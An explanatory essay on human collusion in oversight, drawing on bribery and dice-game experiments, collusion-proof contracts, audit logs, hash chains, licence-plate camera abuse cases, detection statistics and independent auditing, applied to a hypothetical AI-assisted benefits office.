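In the model, each person's willingness to collude is fixed before anyone asks them. But in experiments, people who first voted against a corrupt deal often changed their minds once they had a partner who wanted it.

The clearest example comes from a bribery game that Schickora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, ran with 192 participants in Munich. "Four eyes" is a common name for joint approval by two people. In each of ten rounds, a participant playing a client could send an official a bribe of up to 12 points, which the experimenter tripled. The official could reject the bribe, keep it and do nothing in return, or accept it and spend 4 points on a favour that gave the client 16 and cost the public 24. The loss fell on other participants or, in some sessions, reduced a donation to Doctors Without Borders. Nothing forced the official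 to deliver the favour, so a client who sent a bribe had to trust the official.

Some clients faced one official, and others faced two who had to decide together. If the two disagreed, they saw each other's choice and voted again. If they still disagreed, they could chat online for a minute. If that didn't bring agreement, the honest option took effect, so each official had a veto.

Corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time with a single official. With two officials, they succeeded 47% of the time when each received the full bribe and 42% when they had to split it. The split version is closer to real life, where a briber who needs two people has to divide the money or find more of it. Clients in that version sent larger bribes.

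The officials' first votes help explain the increase. When each received the full bribe, both voted for the favour straight away in about 24% of cases, nearly the same as the rate for single officials. They disagreed in another 32%. The veto would have blocked all of those deals if the first vote had been final, but the official who had voted no later agreed in 73% of the disagreements, or 53% when the two split the bribe. Many pairs argued about how to keep the client paying, while only about one message in eight mentioned the harm to others.

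Joint approval worked better in a different experiment. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, put the second approver on the briber's side, as a company might by requiring two managers to approve a payment. This made no difference when people played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

The two experiments differ in who needed approval and in whether the partners could talk, since Schickora's officials could chat but the two bribers in the other experiment could not. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten 2018), a student seminar paper from the University of Passau, tested whether talking explains the difference. A firm could offer a bribe to two officials, and the deal went through only if both accepted. The computer formed new groups each round, and in half of the design the officials had 30 seconds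 to chat before deciding.

Individual officials accepted bribes about as often with a chat (52%) as without one (50%), but chatting made the two officials in a pair more likely to make the same choice. Without a chat, both accepted 25% of bribes, as expected if they decided independently. With a chat, both accepted 41%. Joint refusals also rose, from 25% to 38%, so some pairs talked each other out of accepting. In the model's terms, half a minute of conversation between near-strangers raised the correlation between their decisions from about zero to more than 0.5.

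This study was small, with 177 participants rewarded with snacks, and its significance tests treat repeated choices by the same person as independent. It also can't show that talking always favours corruption. But Horten describes another experiment, run in China and Germany by Frank and colleagues, in which groups of three could talk and joint decisions again did not reduce bribery.

### Lying together without a bribe

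An officer and an approver may collude without ever discussing it, if they notice that both of them gain when neither asks questions. Weisel and Shalvi studied this kind of collusion with a dice game in *Corrupt Collaboration*. One player rolled a die in private and reported the result. The other player saw that number, then also rolled in private and reported a result. If the two reports matched, each player earned that number in euros; if not, neither earned anything. Twenty pairs in Germany each played twenty rounds.

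These pairs reported a match in 81.5% of rounds, whereas 16.7% would be expected from honest pairs. People who played both parts alone reported matches in 54.9% of rounds. Half of the second players reported a match in every round, and the first player's behaviour seems to have encouraged them. In the five pairs where the first player reported a six every time, the second player always matched it. In the other fifteen pairs, only five second players reported a match in every round.

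Matches fell sharply, to about 42%, when the second player received a flat €1 whatever happened. This resembles the position of an approver whose salary doesn't depend on the officer's results. An office that gives both of them a bonus for the same fraud-savings target puts them in the position of the pairs who lied most. But second players on flat pay still lied purely for their partner's benefit, reporting more than twice as many matches as chance would produce.

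Weisel and Shalvi obtained similar results in Britain. Wouda and colleagues later repeated the experiment and found the same pattern but a smaller effect, according to *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*.

*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021), the largest review of this kind of research, covers 123 experimental conditions and 10,923 participants. In repeated games, people lied more when their partners lied, and lying increased as the game went on. Groups of three lied about as much as pairs, which suggests that adding a third approver may not help. The review had no data on larger groups for this comparison.

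People in real offices probably collude less than players in these games. In the review, groups in laboratories averaged 47% on a scale where 0% means honest reporting and 100% means the most profitable lie, while groups in field settings averaged 13%. Groups also lied less when the lie hurt a third party instead of the experimenter's budget, although this effect was clear in only one of three types of task. Leib and colleagues left out every experiment that punished lying, whereas an officer who signs a false refusal could lose her job, as well as harm a claimant whose name she knows. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often officers collude, but one partner probably influences the other in offices too.

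The partners' character also mattered. In one experiment included in the review, Gross and De Dreu sorted people in advance by whether they tended to follow rules. Pairs of rule followers scored about 16% on the same scale, and pairs of rule breakers scored about 41%. A rule-breaking officer who may choose his own approver could pick another rule breaker.

### What it costs to outbid a bribe

An organisation can also try to make honesty pay better than collusion. Jean Tirole worked out what this costs in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). His model has an owner, a supervisor and a worker. Output depends on the worker's effort and on how easy the job is. The worker always knows how easy it is, but the owner doesn't. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of how easy it is, which she can hide but can't forge.

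Without proof that a job was easy, the owner has to leave the worker some extra profit, R, on an easy job, because otherwise the worker would pretend that it was hard and do less. Proof would let the owner take R back, so the worker would pay the supervisor up to R to hide it. If the supervisor can receive this payment without loss or risk, the owner has to reward her with at least R for handing the proof over.

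Tirole showed that the owner can do no better than a collusion-proof contract, one that leaves the supervisor and the worker nothing to gain from a secret deal. But this contract costs more than one for a supervisor who would never collude. Her pay has to rise when she finds proof and fall when she doesn't, and if she dislikes risk, she will want to be compensated for the uncertainty. The owner can also reduce the temptation to collude by shrinking R, which means demanding less effort from workers who claim that the job is hard and accepting lower output.

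In the benefits office, suppose a property developer pays a caseworker €5,000 for a wrongful refusal that needs an approver's signature. The caseworker could offer the approver nearly all of it, so the office would have to promise her about €5,000 for each attempt she exposes. If a bribed approver would face a 20% chance of losing €20,000 in wages and fines, she would demand €4,000 to cover that risk, and a reward of just over €1,000 would be enough. Better detection therefore makes the collusion-proof contract cheaper. Adding a second approver who can also claim a reward has the same effect, because the caseworker has to outbid both rewards with the same €5,000.

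The assumption that the supervisor can't forge proof is hard to meet here, because whether a claimant's evidence was sufficient is often a matter of judgement. An approver who earns €1,000 for exposing a corrupt refusal has a reason to accuse an honest caseworker whose decision looks odd, or to threaten him with an accusation unless he pays her. Rewards work better for exposing acts that leave firm evidence, such as a bank transfer or a written offer. The model also assumes that the principal at the top wants the truth. If the principal is part of the scheme, nobody has a reason to pay for exposing it.

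### Choosing the second approver

Most offices will rely on changing who approves, because that doesn't require paying bonuses. The four usual methods hinder collusion in different ways, and each has a drawback.

| Method | What it makes harder | Delay | Lost expertise | How colluders may get round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Choosing an accomplice | Small, unless a case has to wait for the person drawn | The approver may not know this type of case | Waiting until an accomplice comes up, or controlling the software that draws names |
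| Rotation | Building trust over many cases | Handovers, and slower work by newcomers | Large, since local knowledge leaves with each move | Recruiting the newcomer, or moving together |
| A separate chain of command | Pressure from a shared boss, and team loyalty | Often long, because two offices have different priorities | The outsider knows less about local facts | Going to someone senior enough to direct both offices |
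| A larger panel | Recruiting enough people | Grows with each member | Little in the case itself, but experts have less time for other work | Persuading doubters, or using a veto to block a fair decision |

Random assignment works better when more people can do the job. If only four officers understand disability claims and two of them collude, a random draw from the other three will pick the accomplice a third of the time. The office could draw from all fifty officers instead, but then most approvers would have to trust the specialist they are supposed to check. Training more people in each type of case is expensive, but it may strengthen this safeguard more than a better lottery would.

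The evidence for rotation comes mainly from Klaus Abbink, who tested it in 2004 with a bribery game much like Schickora's. In one version, the same briber and official stayed together throughout. In the other, Abbink paired them anew each round, so neither could count on the other to return a favour later. This reduced both bribes and the number of harmful decisions that officials made in return. A real office couldn't move its staff that often, and its newcomers, unlike players in a laboratory game, may need months to learn the district. Abbink's rotation also separated officials from the people who bribed them, which is different from changing which colleagues approve each other's work. Horten's officials had new partners every round and still managed to coordinate.

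Laux notes the same trade-off for outside auditors, since fixed terms may make them more independent but less competent. An office could limit the loss by rotating only the approvers and leaving in place the caseworkers who know the district.

A separate chain of command is the best protection against a corrupt local manager. If the approver works in another city and a different director decides on her promotion, the manager can't order her to sign, and she is less loyal to the team. But she will be slower to recognise that an address is a hostel or that a local employer always issues late payslips. Separation also doesn't help when the pressure comes from above both chains of command. At ICE the pressure to detain came from the top of the government, and an approver from another field office would have been under the same orders.

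Requiring more people to approve makes collusion much less likely if they decide independently. If two randomly assigned approvers each have a 2% chance of agreeing with a corrupt officer, his chance of getting both is 0.02 × 0.02, or 1 in 2,500. But people quickly lose their independence once they start talking. Requiring unanimity also gives every member a veto. Suppose a grant needs five signatures, and 2% of officers would block a deserving applicant out of malice. The chance that at least one of the five would do so is 1 − 0.98^5, or almost 10%, compared with 2% for a single signature. An office that fears unjust refusals should therefore require several people to refuse and only one to grant. That makes it easier for an officer to approve a friend's false claim, and changing the number of signatures can't remove this trade-off.

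The experiments also suggest an inexpensive change. In Schickora's experiment, officials gave way after seeing each other's votes, and in Horten's, they coordinated by talking before they voted. An office could have the approver record her own view before she sees the officer's decision or speaks to him. If they disagree, the case could go to a third person drawn at random instead of back to the same two. The approver and the officer could still discuss the case afterwards, so the office would not lose what the officer knows. No experiment described here has tested this arrangement with real officials. Two people who have already agreed to collude could text each other first, so it would mainly help an honest approver who has doubts and an insistent colleague.

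The time needed for second approvals depends on which decisions require them. The hypothetical office with 40,000 claimants had 2,000 flags and 200 refusals in a normal year. If a proper second look takes fifteen minutes, checking every flagged case takes 500 hours a year, while checking only the refusals takes 50. The second option protects honest claimants from wrongful refusals, but an officer could still clear a friend's flag without anyone else's agreement.

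## Why do audit logs and pattern review find the abuse slowly?

When a second approver signs without reading, or belongs to the scheme, an organisation can still catch the abuse afterwards, mainly through audit logs and pattern review. An audit log records who did what in a system, when, and for what stated reason. Pattern review searches many of these records for statistical signs of misuse that no single decision shows. In 2026 several police forces used both to find officers abusing police systems. This often took months, even when an officer had left hundreds of entries in the log.

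### What a log records

When a police officer in Savannah, Georgia, looks up a number plate, the software records her account, the date, the time and her stated reason, according to the Savannah Police Department. The cameras come from Flock, which also supplies San Diego. An office that uses AI to decide on benefits could log more, such as the risk score, the threshold in force that day, the system's recommendation and the officer's decision.

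The computer fills in most of these fields automatically, but the officer enters the reason. In technically compliant abuse, only the reason is false, so the log is least reliable on the one field that distinguishes abuse from honest work.

Many stated reasons are also too vague to check. The police records behind The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026) include many searches with a one-word justification such as "investigation". In Joplin, Missouri, an advocacy group obtained the police logs and calculated that 85% of searches had a one-word reason and fewer than 3% had a link to a criminal case. According to a criminal complaint, a Wisconsin officer charged with misconduct labelled searches for his girlfriend's car as "welfare" checks. He has pleaded not guilty.

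San Diego's police found the same weakness in their own log. Since January 2024, officers there have had to enter a case or incident number with each search, according to the San Diego Police Department's *Revised Annual Report Automated License Plate Recognition (ALPR)* (2025). A reviewer can then open the case and check whether the car is connected to it. An officer could still cite a real but unrelated case, and nobody would notice unless a reviewer checked. In a benefits office the requirement would add nothing, because every refusal already belongs to a numbered case.

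The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, with the same postponed dates as its rules on human oversight. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must cover events that help people spot risks and major changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

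These articles are mainly about faults in the system. Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified it. A log for a benefits system could probably comply without naming the officer who overrode a score. None of the three articles requires anyone to search the logs for misuse by staff.

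### What a hash chain can prove

A dishonest overseer with enough access may try to change the log afterwards. A hash-chained log exposes such changes by using a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, changing one letter gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same code.

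Real codes have dozens of characters, but four are enough for an example:

1. The first entry reads "Officer 212 refused claim 5581: insufficient evidence". The software calculates the code of this text, say a3f9, and stores it with the entry.
2. For the second entry, the software joins the new text to a3f9 and calculates the code of both together, say 7c1e.
3. For the third entry, it joins the new text to 7c1e and gets 52d0. It treats every later entry in the same way.

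If eᵢ is the text of entry i and H is the hash function, that entry's code is hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ), so each code depends on every entry before it.

Suppose the officer later changes "refused" to "approved" in the first entry. Anyone who recalculates the entry's code will get something other than a3f9. An administrator who controls the whole log could hide this by recalculating all three codes, but the last one would no longer be 52d0. The office should therefore send the latest code every evening to someone outside its control, such as an auditor, who doesn't need to see the entries. If a recalculated chain no longer produces the code she holds, someone has changed, removed or inserted an entry since she received it.

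The chain can't show that an entry was true when the officer wrote it. If an officer lied by writing "insufficient evidence" about a claimant who had sent all the evidence, the chain preserves that lie unchanged. It also can't reveal an event that was never logged, such as an exception that an officer chose not to offer.

Fraud investigators see both kinds of deception. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), based on a survey of members of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, reports how the fraudsters in their cases hid what they did. Fraudsters altered electronic documents or files in 28% of cases and altered transactions in the accounting system in 14%. A hash chain could expose such changes in any record it covers. But fraudsters created false paper documents in 39% of cases and entered false transactions into the accounts in 19%. The categories overlap because many fraudsters used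 several methods.

### Savannah, San Francisco and London

Between January and July 2026, someone used a Savannah officer's account to run 983 searches for 97 number plates. The officer had given her password to her husband, an agent of the immigration agency ICE, according to IBTimes UK's *ICE Agent Ran 983 Secret License Plate Searches on Mostly Hispanic Drivers*, which draws on records that a local broadcaster obtained. Savannah shares its camera data with more than 1,700 agencies, but not with ICE. The husband said that every search concerned a person ICE was looking for.

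An audit flagged a Georgia police officer's license plate reader account because its use was unusually high. Police1's *Ga. officer fired for sharing ALPR access with ICE officer husband* reports that she told investigators she rarely used the system herself. The log showed the wrong person because every entry carried her name. No entries had been altered, so a hash chain would have verified all 983.

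The department fired her in August, although one supervisor had recommended only an eight-hour suspension. She had broken the department's rules on access. IBTimes UK's *Savannah Police Officer Fired for Giving Flock Login to ICE Agent Husband* reports that investigators did not find that she had broken Georgia's law on plate readers, which lets police share the data with federal agencies for law enforcement.

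The evidence was in the log from January. Flock released its auditing software in April, and the department opened its investigation on 27 July. It dismissed six employees in all. State agents later arrested four of the others over searches allegedly made for personal purposes. The charges remain unproven in court.

The delay was longer elsewhere in Georgia. AJC's *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* (2026) reports that state agents arrested a former Polk County officer over alleged misuse in 2024 and 2025. By August 2026, only about one agency in four had switched on Flock's auditing software. CBS News' *4 Savannah officers arrested over Flock Safety misuse* reports that the company plans to require the software and case codes for searches.

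FOX LA's *San Francisco PD audit shows Flock cameras accessed* reports that in May 2026 the city's police found 299 improper searches of its camera data, made over about a year. These were 0.005% of all searches, which implies a total of about six million, and high volume played no part in their discovery. California restricts sharing such data with federal and out-of-state agencies. The police had given access to a regional intelligence centre, which let in analysts from another organisation, and those analysts ran searches for outside agencies. According to CBS News' *Audit shows San Francisco police Flock license plate camera data accessed*, their organisation told the police that the analysts did not know about the law.

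The stated reasons for the searches ranged from homicide to poaching, according to Mission Local (2026), and may all have been true. The searches were improper because of who had asked for them. An auditor can check that for one search as easily as for 299, but only if she looks. Each request also went to between 531 and 763 other agencies, so hundreds of logs probably held the same evidence, yet San Francisco's police say they were the first to notice the problem. Even then, they could not say what the outside agencies had learned. KALW's *San Francisco police suspend Flock camera network access following 'improper queries'* (2026) reports the chief saying that the department did not know which queries had produced "a real hit".

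London's Metropolitan Police used software from the US company Palantir to combine and compare data on each officer's sickness, overtime, expenses and building access, and on public complaints about them. The pilot lasted a week and officers did not know about it, according to Feldman's *Met could expand Palantir AI use after rogue officer crackdown*. The force began assessing 98 officers for misconduct over alleged abuse of the shift-rostering system for personal gain, and sent prevention notices to 500 more. It also began assessing 42 senior officers who had allegedly claimed to be in the office when they were not, according to The Justice Gap's *Met using Palantir AI to root out corrupt officers* (2026).

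Even with the software, the force did not detect abuse immediately. It dismissed the head of its volunteer officers for using his work phone to copy intimate images of a woman in July and August 2025, according to Hits Radio's *Chief of Met volunteer force fired over intimate images after Palantir probe*. His conduct was discovered only during the week-long operation. The force also flagged 30 officers for "suspicious behaviour" that it described as uncorroborated.

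The Metropolitan Police Federation, which represents more than 30,000 officers, said nobody had told it about these plans. It objected to "automated suspicion" and to location tracking that could follow officers home. It advised members to take "extreme caution" when carrying work devices off duty, and is considering a legal claim based on the right to private life, according to Help Net Security's *Met Police face criticism for using AI to spy* (2026). Adshead (2026) writes in *Met Palantir pilot* that the pilot's data protection assessment has gaps on transparency and staff consultation.

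Sampson, a former UK surveillance camera commissioner, asks in *Police use of AI ‘outrageous and unforgivable privacy invasion’* whether an employee could account for every meeting, journey and call she had made in a year. He points to the British sub-postmasters, many of whom the Post Office prosecuted over shortfalls that existed only in its faulty accounting software. Monitoring police officers could produce the same kind of error and wrongly implicate honest ones, while a dishonest officer who knows about the monitoring can leave his work phone at home.

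Politics has also affected the project. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, blocked a Palantir contract in June 2026 over the objections of the head of the force (Wood, 2026, *Met chief says London will be ‘less safe’ after Khan blocks Palantir*). Palantir has since returned for another pilot (Jaffer, 2026, *Low public trust in Met police AI as Palantir returns*).

### Had the volume stayed normal

With ten searches a month, the Savannah account might have looked like any other. Flock's software also looks for repeated searches for the same car and for searches by officers who are off duty. The husband searched for each plate about ten times on average, so repetition might still have given him away. But somebody who knew about these checks could avoid them by searching for each car only once, during his wife's shifts.

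The San Francisco searches would have been just as easy to find if there had been only three, provided the analysts recorded who had asked for them. Someone who knew the law and wanted to evade it would have left that out. In London, the building's door records could contradict a false claim about even one day in the office, so a cautious officer would gain little by lying less often.

These checks would do little against the three officers in the hypothetical benefits office, because no second record contradicts the caseworker's view that the evidence was insufficient. Somebody has to reopen the file and judge the evidence again to show that he was wrong.

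Evidence from police use of license plate readers suggests that internal checks miss much of the abuse, even when there are many cases. Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* collects dozens of alleged cases from news reports and public records. Only a few began with an internal investigation, and most came to light after a victim complained. In some, reporters noticed strange patterns in logs the police had published. The institute is a law firm suing two cities over these cameras, so it has an interest in showing that internal checks fail, but it lists each case individually.

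A Georgia police chief used cameras to search for the cars of his former girlfriend and her daughter about 600 times over roughly 13 months, often between midnight and 4 a.m., according to The Washington Post. The former girlfriend found out because he told her he had used the cameras, and she later looked up her plate on a website that collects public logs. State agents arrested him in November 2025, and he died before trial.

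Running only a small number of searches doesn't always keep an officer from being caught. In Little Rock, Arkansas, an audit caught one who had searched for his former girlfriend's plates 28 times in ten days. Repeated searches for one person are easier to notice than a single search for each of 28 people. WSB-TV's *Sandy Springs police officer terminated after allegedly using city’s Flock cameras* reports that a city investigation in Sandy Springs, Georgia, found that a reserve sergeant had used the cameras for personal gain, but only after a former employee of a private company reported him. The company denies asking for the searches or receiving the data.

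### Twenty abusive actions in 100,000

Better software can search for subtler signs than volume, but rare misconduct is still hard to pick out. Suppose an organisation's staff take 100,000 logged actions a month, of which 20 are abusive, and a detector catches 90% of the abusive actions and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It finds 18 of the 20 abusive actions but also flags about 1,000 of the 99,980 honest ones, so fewer than 2% of its alerts concern real abuse.

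Checking these alerts at fifteen minutes each would take about 250 hours a month, more than one full-time job. After fifty innocent explanations in a row, the reviewer may start to accept them without much thought. For half the alerts to be true, the detector would have to flag only 18 honest actions a month, fewer than one in 5,000.

Grouping the alerts by officer helps. If 100 officers each take 1,000 actions a month, an honest officer gets about 10 false alerts, and most get between 4 and 16. An officer who committed all 20 abuses would have about 28 alerts and would stand out. But if ten colluders committed two abuses each, each would have about 12 alerts, which is within the normal range for honest officers.

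### How many refusals it takes

A reviewer can also compare rates over time. In the benefits office, where the analyst had lowered one district's threshold and the caseworker had doubled his refusal rate, the district produces 200 flagged cases a year, or about 17 a month. Suppose the reviewer knows that the normal refusal rate is 10% and wants to test whether it has risen to 20%. She accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of noticing if the rate has doubled. The number of cases she needs is approximately

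n = (z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)².

Here p₀ is the normal rate and p₁ is the raised one. The normal distribution gives z₁ = 1.645 for the 5% and z₂ = 0.842 for the 80%. With rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the formula gives (1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4)² / 0.1², or about 69 cases. At 17 cases a month, collecting them takes about four months.

This assumes that she already suspects the right people. If she screens 100 pairs of officers with the same test, she will wrongly flag about five pairs even if everyone is honest. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% false-positive rate by 100. This raises z₁ to 3.29, so she needs about 175 cases, or ten months of data, from each pair.

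| True refusal rate | Testing one suspected pair | Screening 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69 cases, about 4 months | 175 cases, about 10 months |
| 15% | 252 cases, about 15 months | 663 cases, about 40 months |

Colluders gain far more from caution than from having many innocent colleagues. An office of fifty officers has 1,225 possible pairs, but correcting for all of them would raise the number of cases the reviewer needs only from 175 to about 230. If the caseworker refuses 15% instead of 20%, the reviewer needs 663. The required number grows roughly with the square of the precision she needs, so halving the increase in the refusal rate nearly quadruples the number of cases.

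The cautious group can also do more damage in total. At a 20% refusal rate, the district has 30 more refusals a year than normal, or 25 in the ten months before detection. At 15% it has 20 more a year, but detection takes 40 months, and by then the extra refusals total about 67.

An office that deleted its logs after the AI Act's six-month minimum would have logs for only about 100 of the district's cases at any time. With the correction for 100 pairs, a test on those cases would detect the doubled rate about half the time and the rise to 15% about 9% of the time. Other laws may keep case files available for longer, but the files may not show the threshold that applied at the time.

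The reviewer can detect the abuse from fewer cases if she knows about the lower threshold, because an honest caseworker would refuse fewer of the 100 people it added. If he would refuse 5% of them, the honest rate for the whole group is 7.5%, and a single test against 20% needs only about 38 cases. She needs the threshold settings as well as the decisions to do this, and if the analyst supplies the settings, she depends on one of the colluders.

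Assigning approvers at random makes collusion harder, but it also makes collusion harder to detect. If a corrupt officer handles 200 cases a year and is paired with his accomplice in only four of them, collecting 69 cases from that pair takes about 17 years. The pair would also do much less harm in that time, so the delay doesn't justify letting officers choose their own approvers.

All these figures depend on honest refusal rates staying the same. A recession, a new form or a transfer of harder cases could also push the rate up. A significant result means that something has probably changed, but the reviewer still has to read the files to find out what.

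### Checking after every case

A reviewer who has to wait for 175 cases would want to check earlier, but repeating the test as cases come in raises the chance of a false alarm. Sequential tests solve this by setting limits that account for a check after every case. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known version during the Second World War.

In the benefits office, the reviewer would start with a score of 1. A refusal is twice as likely at a refusal rate of 20% as at 10%, so she would multiply the score by 2 after each refusal. After each case the caseworker doesn't refuse, she would multiply it by about 0.89 (0.8/0.9). She would raise the alarm if the score reached 16 (0.8/0.05) and stop with no finding if it fell to about 0.21 (0.2/0.95). Four refusals in a row at the start would be enough for an alarm.

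If the true rate is 20%, this test reaches a result after about 43 cases on average, compared with 69 for the fixed test. When she screens 100 pairs, the alarm limit rises from 16 to 1,600, and the test takes about 126 cases on average, or seven and a half months instead of ten. For continuous monitoring, she would restart the score after each result.

The best-known case in which such a test might have helped is that of Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester who murdered his patients. A public inquiry identified 215 people he killed between 1975 and 1998. David Spiegelhalter and colleagues later applied a sequential test to the deaths among his older patients, comparing them with the number that would be normal for other doctors. They set strict limits for raising an alarm, because a real system would have to monitor tens of thousands of doctors at once. The test would have raised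 the alarm in the mid-1980s, after Shipman had killed dozens of people but before he killed well over a hundred more.

In this analysis, the researchers already knew which doctor to examine and what he had done. When others later monitored practising doctors this way, they found one with a higher death rate than Shipman's. That doctor worked in a town with many retirement homes and helped dying patients stay at home instead of going to hospital. Deaths are also easier to count than wrongful refusals, which are recorded as ordinary refusals unless somebody overturns them.

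Shipman was eventually exposed when he forged a victim's will and the victim's daughter, a solicitor, became suspicious. The log on his surgery's computer helped to convict him, but only once somebody had a reason to read it. When he added false symptoms to patients' records and backdated them, the computer stored the time he actually typed them.

### What detected frauds suggest

Workplace fraud is the best guide to collusion among overseers of AI, for whom no comparable figures exist. ACFE collected 2,402 fraud cases from 143 countries and territories that investigators had examined between January 2024 and September 2025. Two or more people took part in 49% of the cases. The median loss was $55,000 when one person acted alone and $224,000 when two or more took part.

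These frauds lasted a median of 12 months whether one person, two people or a larger group took part, but the median loss was $27,000 a month for groups of three or more and $4,600 a month for one person. A larger group can defeat more checks, but it also has more members who might make a mistake or talk, and these effects on duration may cancel out. The survey may also miss the frauds that groups hide best.

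Rank mattered much more. The median fraud lasted 8 months among ordinary employees, 14 among managers and 23 among owners and executives. Senior people can often influence who checks their work and what the checkers see. If the same holds for oversight of AI, a director who misuses her power to change a system could go undetected much longer than a caseworker who misuses an override.

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Automated transaction monitoring first detected only about 3%, although 49% of the organisations had some form of proactive data monitoring. Colleagues can notice signs that no transaction log contains, such as a fraudster living beyond their means, which was true in 39% of cases.

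The survey also compares organisations with and without particular safeguards. The median fraud lasted 9 months and cost $70,000 in organisations that monitored their data, compared with 16 months and $150,000 in those that didn't. With surprise audits, it lasted 8 months and cost $74,000, compared with 16 months and $149,000 without them. These differences don't prove that the safeguards caused the improvement. Of the organisations with at least 100 employees, 58% monitored their data, compared with 17% of smaller ones. Larger organisations also tend to have more safeguards of other kinds, which may partly explain the better results.

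The survey covers only discovered frauds, and it asked each investigator for the largest recent case, so it can't show how many schemes are never found. Unjust decisions may also take longer to detect than its 12-month median. When an employee steals money, the theft can leave a gap in the accounts, and the employer has a reason to look for it. But when a benefits office wrongly refuses a claim, it saves money and its accounts still balance.

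## What makes an outside review independent enough to work?

An outside reviewer makes collusion harder only if the colluding officers can't control her. In the imaginary benefits office, somebody has to reopen the caseworker's files to show that he refused honest claims. His manager may be too busy, or pleased with the savings, so an outsider is the obvious choice. Until now the caseworker and the complaints officer could keep a wrongful refusal in place by themselves, and an outside reviewer should mean they need a third person's cooperation. But if the complaints officer can hire a reviewer he knows to be careless, the two of them are still enough, and the office also has a favourable report to show anyone who asks.

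### Six questions about a reviewer

A reviewer's independence depends on who selects, pays, and can dismiss her, who controls the records she needs, who decides whether to publish her findings, and whether she can reverse a decision.

An officer who selects the reviewer can get a favorable review without bribing anybody. He can ask several firms how they would approach the job and hire the one that proposes to check whether every file contains a signed form, a test that every file will pass.

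An office that pays for its own review can influence the reviewer even if somebody else chose them. A firm that hopes for next year's contract may lose it by writing a harsh report. The office can also offer a fee that covers only two days, which is long enough to read summaries but not to reopen forty files.

If the reviewer turns out to be honest and thorough, the officers may try to get rid of her. They can do this without mentioning her findings, for example through a reorganisation or a contract that ends a month before her report is due. A fixed term protects her from this, provided that nobody under review can shorten it.

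Control of the records may be the colluders' most useful power. A caseworker who picks the files for review will pick fair ones. Even if the reviewer picks them, the caseworker's finding of "insufficient evidence" will look correct if he has removed the claimant's payslips. The reviewer has to draw her own sample from the full list of cases, take the threshold settings from the system instead of from the analyst, and be free to ask claimants what they sent. In the humanities grants case, the documents that the government first chose to produce did not show who had selected the grants.

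If a report goes only to the director, he can withhold it. Officers can also delay it with repeated requests for corrections, or release a summary that leaves out the criticisms. None of this works if the reviewer may publish the report on a set date without anyone's approval, with claimants' names removed.

A reviewer who can only make recommendations leaves the people she has criticised to decide whether to act. They can accept every recommendation, promise more training and never pay the claimants. But if she can reverse decisions, people with false claims have a reason to bribe her instead of the caseworker. One compromise is to let her suspend a refusal and send the case to an officer chosen at random, so that she can't grant a claim alone.

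### Factories that chose their own auditors

The best evidence on selection and pay comes from a two-year trial in the western Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the trial with the state's environmental regulator and describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, a court order had required many heavily polluting plants in the state to have an auditor measure their emissions in three seasons each year and report to the regulator. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor.

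The rules already included safeguards. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could lose their certification for false reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet auditors and people at the plants said in interviews that a plant could buy a report for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300). A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

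The trial covered 473 plants. About half kept the old system, and the researchers changed four things for the others:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, which was enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These colleges never audited this class of plant themselves.
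- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors hired by the plants reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but the repeat measurements, known as back-checks, showed 59% of plants above it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, with 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the back-checks.

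Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at plants that had not hired them, so the improvement didn't come only from recruiting more honest firms. The plants also reduced their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of this reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to face severe penalties. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

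Some misconduct continued in the reformed group, where 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of back-checks. Plants could also still avoid the review altogether by not filing an audit report. Roughly three in ten filed none each year, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that under the old system the dirtiest plants were especially likely not to file.

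The trial tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, although the researchers did not randomise its timing. They argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor if there were no back-checks, and an auditor known to be lenient would still attract clients if assignment were not random, even with back-checks.

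Inspecting plants more often achieved less. The team's other report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), describes a second experiment in which recently retired officials helped raise the number of government inspections from about two to four a year. The regulator cited more plants for violations, but in a preliminary analysis their pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still lay between an inspection and a penalty.

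### Audited roads in Java, audited towns in Brazil

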